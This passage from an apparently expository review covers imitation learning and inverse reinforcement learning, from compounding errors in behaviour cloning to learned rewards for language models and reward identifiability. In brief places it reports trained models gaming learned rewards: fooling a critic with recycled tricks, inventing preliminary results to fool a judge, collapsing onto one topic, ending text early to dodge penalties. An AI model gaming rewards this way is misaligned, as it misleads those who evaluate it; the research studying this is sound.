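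A learner trained by cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle row. With the same numbers as before, it slips into the bottom row in 10% of episodes and stays there for 99 steps, so it loses 9.9 on average. A learner that tries out the whole episode can discover that it should move up first. A slip at the second step then only takes it back to the middle row, and it loses nothing. Cloning would count moving up as an error, because the expert never did it.

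The example only works if every allowed reward treats the top two rows alike. If one of them favoured the middle row alone, a learner that moved up would score very badly on it, because in 90% of episodes it would stay in a row the expert never entered. IRL would then keep the learner in the middle row, where it would occasionally slip. So the benefit of the rollouts, like the simplicity argument, depends on the programmer choosing a suitably small set of rewards.

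### Rollouts without a reward

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell obtained their linear bound without a reward function. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), starts by cloning the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the cloned policy and records the states the policy reaches, and the expert supplies the action to take in each. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. In their experiments, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

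Training in the states the learner itself reaches therefore protects against compounding errors, and a learner can do this without a reward. The reward is useful when the expert isn't available to answer questions, because it gives the learner some way to judge its actions in states that no demonstration covers. But it is less informative than an expert's answer. When a car is at the right-hand edge of the lane, an expert can say "steer left", whereas a low reward only indicates that the car shouldn't be there, so the learner has to find the way back by trial and error.

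### The price of practice

As the first section mentioned, the trial and error in standard IRL can require a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a tree in which the learner chooses left or right at every step. Only the leftmost endpoint gives any true reward, and the expert always goes left. While the program is still adjusting the reward, it may also mistakenly reward another endpoint. To find the endpoints with rewards, a standard reinforcement learning program may have to try every path, and with 100 steps there are about $10^{30}$ of them.

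Swamy and colleagues' remedy is to start practice runs from the expert's states. One of their algorithms does this backwards, beginning with the last step. It places the learner in states the expert occupied at that step and finds a good policy for it. It then repeats this for each earlier step, letting the learner finish the episode with the policies it already has. The learner never has to search for the expert's path, and the number of interactions needed for each step's policy grows only with the cube of $T$.

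But the quadratic penalty can return. The learner has practised from the expert's states, so its training error measures its performance from those states. In a real run, an early mistake can lead it to a state it has never practised from. Swamy and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be of order $T^2$ times the training error, the same rate as for cloning. The method still does better than cloning in some problems, including the three-row example, because each practice run continues to the end of the episode and the learner sees what a mistake leads to.

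They therefore suggest starting some practice runs from the expert's states and others from the ordinary starting point. This algorithm, FILTER, has a shortfall of at most the smaller of $\bar\varepsilon T^2$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}T$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the error measured from the expert's states. Nobody has proved how quickly training on the mixture reduces either error. In simulated walking tasks, starting half of the runs from the expert's states worked better than starting all of them there. In mazes, where exploration is harder, starting every run from an expert state worked best. FILTER learned faster than IRL without these resets in four of the five environments.

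The experiments also provide some evidence for cloning. With 25 demonstrations, cloning already matched the expert on the ordinary versions of the walking tasks. Swamy and colleagues had to make these tasks harder, by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one, so that the comparison would be informative.

Resets also require a simulator, or some other way to place the learner in any state. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can start a real robot halfway through a backflip. They instead assign low values to actions outside the available data. In the tree, the expert never goes right, so the learner assigns going right a low value and doesn't explore those branches. The learner still performs rollouts, which the program uses to correct the reward and to add examples of recovering from small mistakes.

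Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cite several experiments in which cloning the expert first and then using IRL to improve the result brought little benefit, because the cloned policy quickly got worse when adversarial training began. They attribute this to the reward, which starts out random and may therefore favour quite different behaviour. They instead use the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the starting reward, for which the cloned policy is soft-optimal, as the previous section showed. They prove that this improves the guarantee under mild assumptions, and in their experiments it performed better than existing adversarial methods.

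### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

These methods try to remove a penalty that cloning may not have in the first place. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard form described in the first section. Let $R$ be the largest total reward available in an episode, $n$ the number of demonstrations, and $\Pi$ a finite set of candidate policies. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's shortfall is at most

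$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of steps, $T$, doesn't appear in the formula. If the total reward is at most 1, as when the learner either reaches a goal or doesn't, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. The older analysis of cloning gave a bound proportional to $RT$, which is $T^2$ in the second case.

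Ross and Bagnell's $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is still correct. The older analysis got a quadratic rate by combining it with the largest error rate $\varepsilon$ possible after $n$ demonstrations, but these two worst cases can't happen together. The error rate is largest when a few bad episodes contain a mistake at nearly every step, whereas the bound is reached only when mistakes are spread out, with about one in each bad episode.

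Foster and colleagues instead consider the proportion of episodes that contain any disagreement with the expert. The learner loses at most $R$ in reward in each of these episodes, and their proportion falls as $1/n$, however long the episodes are. The proportion is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The expert's episodes are therefore enough to estimate the proportion for the learner.

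This result holds only if the set $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and doesn't get much larger as the task gets longer. The second condition usually holds when the same network chooses the action at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, as in the three-row example, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the quadratic rate returns. DAgger can still do better than cloning in that case.

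If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ if every step carries a reward. Being able to question the expert doesn't help in general, since Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound that also covers interactive methods. They prove a similar lower bound for deterministic experts, which holds even in a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Asking questions does help in particular problems, such as the two-step tasks they construct, in which the expert's first action is hard to predict but easy to correct afterwards. Viano and colleagues' method also exploits this advantage.

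To test the theory, Foster and colleagues varied the length of several tasks while keeping the expert's total reward fixed. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemies. As tasks grew from 50 to 500 steps, the learner's shortfall changed little in both environments, and in Beamrider it fell slightly. They suggest this is because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

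Length mattered more in two other tasks. A small language model that had to close sequences of brackets in the right order failed more often when the sequences were longer, and performance in a simple driving game got slightly worse with length. Foster and colleagues explain this by the expert's policy becoming more complicated. Their rough measure of complexity, the size of the expert network's weights, grew with length, particularly in the bracket task. In all these experiments, the learner had the same kind of network as the expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's policy, but this often isn't true outside the laboratory.

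### When the learner can't copy the expert

Sometimes no policy available to the learner matches the expert everywhere, which researchers call misspecification of the learner's policy class. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise hand gestures that a human driver understands at a junction, and a robot copying a person has different joints from the person.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that cloning's error then grows with episode length again. They measure error as the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes. Even with unlimited data, cloning can choose a policy whose squared distance is about $T$ times that of the best policy available. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same problem, including interactive methods such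 as DAgger. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this factor, but the method that extracts it requires solving a difficult two-player game. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as $T$ grows for a simple family of text models.

For many purposes, though, the learner only needs to earn as much reward as the expert. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes practice essential. A learner that can't avoid all mistakes should make harmless ones, and it has to try mistakes out to learn which are harmless. In the worst case this also takes an exponential number of interactions, even with an expert who answers questions, so they look for a condition that makes the problem manageable.

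Their condition compares two improvements to the learner's current policy, both measured in the expert's states. The first is the most the learner could gain if it could take any action at all, and the second is the most it could gain with the policies it actually has. Let $\epsilon_\Pi$ be the largest difference between the two over all the learner's policies and all allowed rewards. With unlimited demonstrations, the shortfall of their algorithm, GUITAR, is at most

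$$T\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\epsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{m}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error left by reinforcement learning, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of allowed rewards and $m$ the number of passes through the loop. More practice reduces the second and third terms, but the first remains. It grows linearly with $T$ only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays about constant, and $\epsilon_\Pi$ can itself be as large as $T$. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition also fails to capture tasks like the cliff, where no policy can recover from a mistake.

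Misspecification makes resets to the expert's states less useful, since the learner may be unable to reach those states or continue from them as the expert would. GUITAR can instead start practice runs from states that a less capable but achievable policy visits. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to get through a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved it, while FILTER, which started from the expert's states, failed. The comparison favoured GUITAR, however, because its starting states came from the best policy the ant could carry out, which nobody would have beforehand in practice. Cloning did poorly throughout, including in tasks where the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's.

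### Continuous actions

Robots raise another difficulty, because a steering angle or a motor's force can take any value in a range. Foster and colleagues count the episodes in which the learner and the expert never disagree. If actions are real numbers, a learner may come very close to the expert's action without ever matching it exactly, so every episode contains a disagreement. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that small differences can grow exponentially. They construct problems in which a learner with a smooth, deterministic policy has an error in action at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times its error on the expert's data, where $T$ is the number of steps, until the error reaches a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

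This happens even in stable systems, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away by itself. The construction that shows this has two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates well on the demonstrations will therefore destabilise at least one system, and its small errors will compound there. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

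Learning a reward doesn't help by itself. The proof applies to any method that works only from recorded demonstrations, including IRL without rollouts, and even to a learner that knows the true reward. The learner still needs to know the dynamics, which it could learn by practising. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method can keep errors from growing exponentially using recorded demonstrations alone.

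These are worst cases, and errors did not grow this way in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Stable systems also have remedies that need neither a reward nor practice. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. In the simulation, errors were smaller with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and smaller still when it chose actions in chunks of four or eight.

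Another remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes how to spread them out by adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the learner sees how the expert corrects the resulting deviations. In the systems the paper studies, a fixed amount of noise is enough for near-optimal imitation, without repeatedly querying the expert, as DAgger does. But this method requires disturbing the expert during recording, so it can't be applied to existing demonstrations.

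## What does a learned reward add when language models learn from demonstrations?

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. These dynamics are deterministic and the programmer knows them exactly, so the model can practise simply by writing. Supervised fine-tuning clones the demonstrations, which are texts by people or stronger models. A learned reward instead lets the programmer score texts that the model writes itself.

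### Exposure bias

During fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from text the expert wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias", and it can make errors compound as they do for the drifting car. One odd word makes the context unfamiliar, which makes another odd word more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the effect in the smallest version (117 million parameters) of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They needed an expert whose probabilities they could look up, so they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The original model continued 20,000 passages from their first 50 tokens to a total length of 512. At each token, they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the expert's. If $\epsilon$ is the average error per token on text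 the expert wrote, the theory puts the total error over $T$ generated tokens between $T\epsilon$, if errors don't compound, and $T^2\epsilon$.

The total error grew faster than the length of the text. When the model always wrote the most likely token, its total error was 61% above the lower limit, and it got stuck repeating text, such as one sentence about a naval blockade. Sampling tokens from slightly flattened probabilities reduced the excess to 25%. Perplexity, the usual test score for language models, barely reflects this problem because it measures predictions on human text. Its correlation with the error per token was almost perfect on human text but only 0.40 during generation.

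Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic, but the total error over 512 tokens was only about 1.6 times the lower limit, compared with 512 times in the worst case. The measurement also relies on the stand-in expert's probabilities for strange, repetitive text, which was also rare in that expert's training data. Other researchers had argued in 2019 that language models recover from such errors by themselves.

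### When a model can't take back a token

A language model can only add to its text, so it cannot remove a mistake the way a driver can steer back to the middle of the lane. If it writes the wrong date in the first line, every later state contains that date.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small artificial problem. An agent has to move along a row of states to a goal, but one time in ten it carries out the wrong action, which can take it off the row. In one version it can return to the row, and in the other it can't. The demonstrations contain no mistakes. Where the agent could return, an IRL method that included practice had a success rate over 11% higher than the same method without practice. Where it couldn't, the gain was much smaller and within the margin of error.

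In some kinds of writing, a model can recover from its mistakes. A model that works through a problem before answering can notice that a result is too high and try another approach. The mistake stays in the text but does no harm if only the final answer counts. Practice should therefore matter more for long reasoning than for a translation or a one-sentence summary. Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon made recovery possible more directly by giving a model a token that deletes the previous one.

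### Fine-tuning with one extra term

An IRL method for language models doesn't have to involve practice at all. Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted inverse soft-Q-learning (IQ-Learn), an existing method that learns a single function $Q$ and derives both the policy and the reward from it. In the soft Bellman equations of the first section, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since the next state $s'$ is certain, the reward is $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, and so

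$$r(s,a) = V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s').$$

They showed that, with a suitable measure of the distance between learner and expert, the method amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning, or maximum likelihood. The second is the square of the model's implied reward, so it penalises large rewards, much as Ng and Russell did. It is a temporal-difference penalty because it compares the values of successive states. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only supervised fine-tuning.

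The network needs no new parts because a language model already computes a raw score for every possible next token. These scores serve as $Q$ and determine $V$. Adding the same constant to all the scores at one position changes $V$ but not the probabilities, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves $V$ undetermined.

If $\gamma = 1$ and the value is zero at the end of the text, the penalty vanishes only when $V(s)$ equals the sum of $-\log \pi$ over the remaining tokens. For example, if two tokens remain, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, $V$ should be $0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08$. So at each position the model has to predict the next token and also estimate how unpredictable the rest of the expert's text will be.

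Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on summaries, school mathematics and English-to-German translation, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy improved slightly on most tasks. In translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 32.3 to 34.6 at the penalty weight that did best on validation data. Outputs also became more varied at a given level of accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning with an added term that rewards randomness made outputs more varied too, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

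These gains seem to come from the penalty preventing overfitting. With small sets of training summaries, ordinary fine-tuning got worse as training went on, while the penalised version didn't. The gains can't come from the model training on its own text, because this version of the method uses only the expert's texts. Adding the model's own translations left the BLEU score at about 34.5. In mathematics, adding the model's own text also barely changed accuracy, though it increased variety.

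Including some of the model's own text in training made the implied reward more informative. The total reward of a new summary then had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the summary's overlap with the human-written version. The correlation with quality was 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for mathematics, perhaps because correctness in mathematics depends only on the final number. The rewards implied by ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero.

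They also tried GAIL, the adversarial method from the first section, and found it hard to stabilise. One reason is that a language model can end the episode at any point. It can avoid negative rewards from the discriminator by stopping at once, and it tends to write until it reaches the length limit when the rewards are positive.

### Learning a reward from worked solutions

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) made an adversarial method, R-AIRL, work for reasoning. It starts from expert traces, which are worked solutions ending in an answer. A second network, the critic, learns to tell good traces from bad ones, and its output becomes the reward.

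Fanconi and colleagues count a trace from the model as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and as bad if it doesn't. They also add corrupted expert traces to the bad set. For arithmetic problems, a program flips signs, alters numbers or swaps the final answer with an intermediate one. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. The good and bad sets then each contain text in both the expert's style and the model's. Under the more obvious labelling, where every expert trace is good and every trace from the model is bad, the critic can succeed by recognising the expert's style.

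The critic reads a trace and gives, at each token $y_t$, a probability $D(y_t)$ that the trace is good, judging from the text up to that point. The reward is

$$r(y_t) = \log D(y_t) - \log\big(1 - D(y_t)\big),$$

which is positive when $D$ is above one half. Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions. The sparse critic scores only the last token, the interval critic every fifteenth token, and the dense critic every token. Where a token has no score of its own, it takes the next one in the trace.

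The model writes eight traces for each question, and each trace's score is the average of its rewards. Training then makes traces with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, while continuing to update the critic. All the tokens in a trace get the same credit, even with the dense critic.

They tested three open models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult ten-option questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly in one attempt. The last column gives results for models trained with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer.

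| Test and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
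| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

The sparse reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. When it won, it led by 14 to 16 points in school mathematics but by less than 2 points on MMLU-Pro and MedReason, where the confidence intervals overlap. The two exceptions were both with Llama, where supervised fine-tuning led by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.9 on MedReason. The verifier did best in all nine cases.

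### Sparse rewards for training, dense rewards for finding errors

The sparse reward was also the best of the three versions in seven of the nine cases. (An appendix lists slightly higher dense scores on MedReason, which would reduce the count to six.) With the dense reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on school mathematics, less than half its score with the sparse one. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes in scoring individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

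How the traces are labeled may add to the problem. If a solution goes wrong in its last line, the dense critic still learns to treat the correct lines before it as signs of a bad trace, while the sparse critic scores only the finished solution. Because training averages the scores over the trace, the model gets no step-by-step guidance to offset the extra noise.

Scores along the trace are useful for locating errors. The researchers took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed one operator or number in each, and looked for the token where the reward fell most sharply. With the dense critic, this token was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The interval critic came within seven tokens in up to 86% of cases, but chance alone would give 56%. The test was favourable because the critic had seen the same kinds of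 corruption in training. For errors that models made on their own, the researchers give examples but no success rate.

The third use is reranking, in which a model writes 16 solutions and the critic picks the one with the highest average reward. This was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and critic. The model that dense training had damaged gained the most, 17.4 points, but still reached only 55.7%. Critics also worked on tests and models other than those they had trained on. Choosing the most common answer matched reranking as the number of solutions grew, and weighting that vote by the reward worked best overall.

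The learned reward's contribution is clearest in reranking, because no expert answer is available for a new question. During training, the expert's answer is available, and comparing the model's answer with it is almost the same as using a verifier. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, leaving out this comparison reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 31%. A programmer with these demonstrations could have rewarded the model for matching the expert's answer instead of learning a reward.

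### Learning from answers alone

Experts often publish answers without the reasoning behind them. Supervised fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to answer immediately. In principle, one could instead train it to reason in whatever way makes the expert's answer most likely. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $z$ the reasoning, that means maximising

$$\log \pi(a \mid q) = \log \sum_z \pi(z, a \mid q),$$

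but the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so nobody can compute it. A reward that depends only on the answer avoids the sum. The model tries out its own reasoning, and training makes reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers more likely.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies this idea in a method called RARO, which needs only pairs of questions and expert answers. A single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic is given this answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks the wrong answer, and a smaller one for a tie.

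Once the learner matches the expert, a critic that is given one answer at a time can do no better than chance at telling them apart, so the reward becomes random noise. This problem also arose in the hallway example, and the side-by-side comparison addresses it. The critic trains on old answers as well as new ones because, without the old ones, the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks that the critic no longer detected.

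*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), which needs the same data but uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the model it trains. The judge is given one answer at a time, without the reasoning, and the reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer came from the expert. RAL skips most of the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold, so that it doesn't become too good at telling the model's answers from the expert's.

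Both groups compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and with a verifier, and Cai and colleagues also tested several other methods that don't use a verifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model or judge tested on each task, except for the puzzle of making 24, where it shows the smaller of two models. The larger model scored four to five points lower on that puzzle with both the learned reward and the verifier.

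| Task | Source | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24 | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Varied mathematics problems | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Reach a target number, in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Find a molecule's formula | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

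In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward came closer to the verifier on the number puzzle than on the varied mathematics problems. That fits the generation-verification gap from the second section, because anyone can check a proposed sum, but checking the answer to a mathematics problem may require solving it. RARO also depended on a capable critic. With the smallest model, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning, when the critic had to judge without reasoning first.

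Bou and colleagues also got better results on the coding task with a larger judge. The model scored 71.8% with a judge its own size and 87.8% with one nearly twenty times larger. RAL's wins over the verifier may be partly due to its longer training. But a learned reward does have one advantage over a right-or-wrong check. If all of a model's attempts at a question are wrong, a verifier gives them the same score and the model learns nothing, whereas the judge tended to give higher scores to answers closer to correct.

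Learned rewards are more valuable where no verifier exists. Cai and colleagues trained models on poems and used GPT-5 to compare the models' poems with the originals. GPT-5 chose the poem by the largest model trained with RARO 25% of the time, against 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. Scientists who saw a real abstract next to a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. The figure was 44% before training and at most 37% for leading commercial models. This reward measures resemblance rather than truth, and the model learned to cite preliminary results from experiments that never took place.

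Another of their experiments shows that it can be important to keep updating the judge. They prompted a model to write research abstracts without naming a subject, and rewarded it when the judge, a fixed commercial model, mistook its abstract for a real one. Although this judge had information that the real abstracts were biomedical, 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which isn't a medical subject. With a judge that kept learning, the model wrote varied biomedical abstracts.

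### Do the gains come from less exposure bias?

None of the three papers on reasoning measures exposure bias as Arora and colleagues did, so their evidence about it is indirect. Most of that evidence suggests a different explanation, at least for the methods that learn from answers alone. Those methods give the model room to reason, which the supervised models they are compared with don't use.

Cai and colleagues varied how many tokens a model could use on the number puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning scored 40.7% at every limit from 256 to 4,096 tokens, while RARO's score rose from 33.1% at 256 tokens to 61.3% at 4,096. RARO's advantage came from using the extra tokens to search for an answer. In one example, the model tried twenty combinations, rejecting each as too high or too low until it found one that worked.

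The multiplication result has a similar explanation. Bou and colleagues tested the supervised model with its reasoning switched off, so its score of 0.5% measures how often a small model can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Supervised fine-tuning did better on the chemistry task, where those steps matter less.

Training on the model's own text isn't enough to produce the gains either. Another of Cai and colleagues' baselines also trained the model on its own reasoning, but rewarded that reasoning according to how likely it made the expert's answer. This baseline scored 2.2% on the number puzzle, against 2.0% for the untrained model. It differed from their method mainly in the reward.

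This still overlaps somewhat with the older argument for practice. A model that rejects a sum as too high and tries again is recovering from a mistake, and the demonstrations never show how to do that because they contain only answers.

R-AIRL comes closest to a fair test of exposure bias, because its supervised model also learns from full worked solutions and writes its own when tested. The large gains in school mathematics could partly come from fewer compounding errors. But the critic also learned which of the model's answers matched the expert's, and supervised fine-tuning did not use that information. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on its own solutions that reach the expert's answer, which uses the same information without learning a reward.

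## How much of the reward can demonstrations reveal?

The methods described so far learn a reward in order to find a good policy, so any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. But an economist who wants to predict how people would respond to a new tax, or a biologist who wants to know what an animal is trying to achieve, needs the reward that the expert actually pursues. Demonstrations may not be enough to find it. The extent to which unlimited demonstrations would determine the reward is called its "identifiability", and it depends on the environment and on how the expert chooses actions.

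### Rewards that explain nothing

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total and is optimal, so a zero reward explains any expert's behavior. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell treated this as a key issue. Ruling out the zero reward doesn't help much, because an observer can assign 1 to the action the expert takes in each state and 0 to every other action. That reward fits any expert who always takes the same action in the same state.

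The scale of the reward is also uncertain. If every reward doubles, the total for every policy doubles, so the best policy does not change. A strictly optimal expert who prefers the kitchen to the library acts the same way whether the preference is slight or overwhelming.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity emerged from research on speeding up reinforcement learning. Programmers often add bonuses to a reward to guide the learner, and these can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the programmer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 from every trip forward and back, and does best by never reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm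 ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

The remedy is to charge for moving back exactly what the learner earned for moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, did this with a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted change in this number to the reward:

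$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2, as it did before the programmer added anything.

To see why shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, add up the extra terms over the first $T$ steps of any trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

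The intermediate terms cancel because each step subtracts what the previous one added. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. If there is no discounting and the episode ends, we can set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, shaping changes the total by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change how policies rank.

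Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition to the reward without this form changes the optimal policy for some dynamics and some original reward. Shaping is therefore the only addition that a programmer who knows nothing about the environment can safely make. The same theorem limits what an observer can infer about a reward, because no amount of optimal behaviour can distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

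### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

An expert who sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about the reward than one who never does. If the expert is soft-optimal, the frequency of the worse action shows how much worse it is. A zero reward also no longer fits all behavior, because it would make the expert indifferent between two rooms and so choose each door half the time. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain that the familiar example of a constant reward has left the false impression that rewards are never identifiable.

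The scale becomes identifiable too if the observer knows the expert's "temperature", a number that divides the values before they go into the exponential. A higher temperature makes choices more random. The soft Bellman equations in the first section set it to 1. Doubling both the temperature and the rewards leaves the choices unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't identify the scale. This is one case of the broader problem of an expert whose irrationality is unknown.

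The previous section rearranged those equations into a formula for the reward when the next state is certain. Where chance plays a part, the formula averages over the possible next states:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The demonstrations provide $\pi$, and we can suppose that the observer knows $p$ and $\gamma$. But the observer doesn't know $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that the demonstrations contain no information about it. Take any function $v$ of the state, put it in place of $V$, and call the result $r$. Then

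$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s).$$

The left-hand side is what $Q(s,a)$ would be if $v$ were the value function. The soft Bellman equation takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these quantities:

$$\log \sum_a e^{\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)} = v(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s).$$

So $v$ solves the equation. The solution is unique when the discount factor is below 1, so $v$ is the value function for this reward, and the soft-optimal policy is $e^{Q-v} = \pi$. Every choice of $v$ therefore gives a reward that fits the expert perfectly. The simplest choice, $v = 0$, gives $r = \log \pi$, the reward from the second section.

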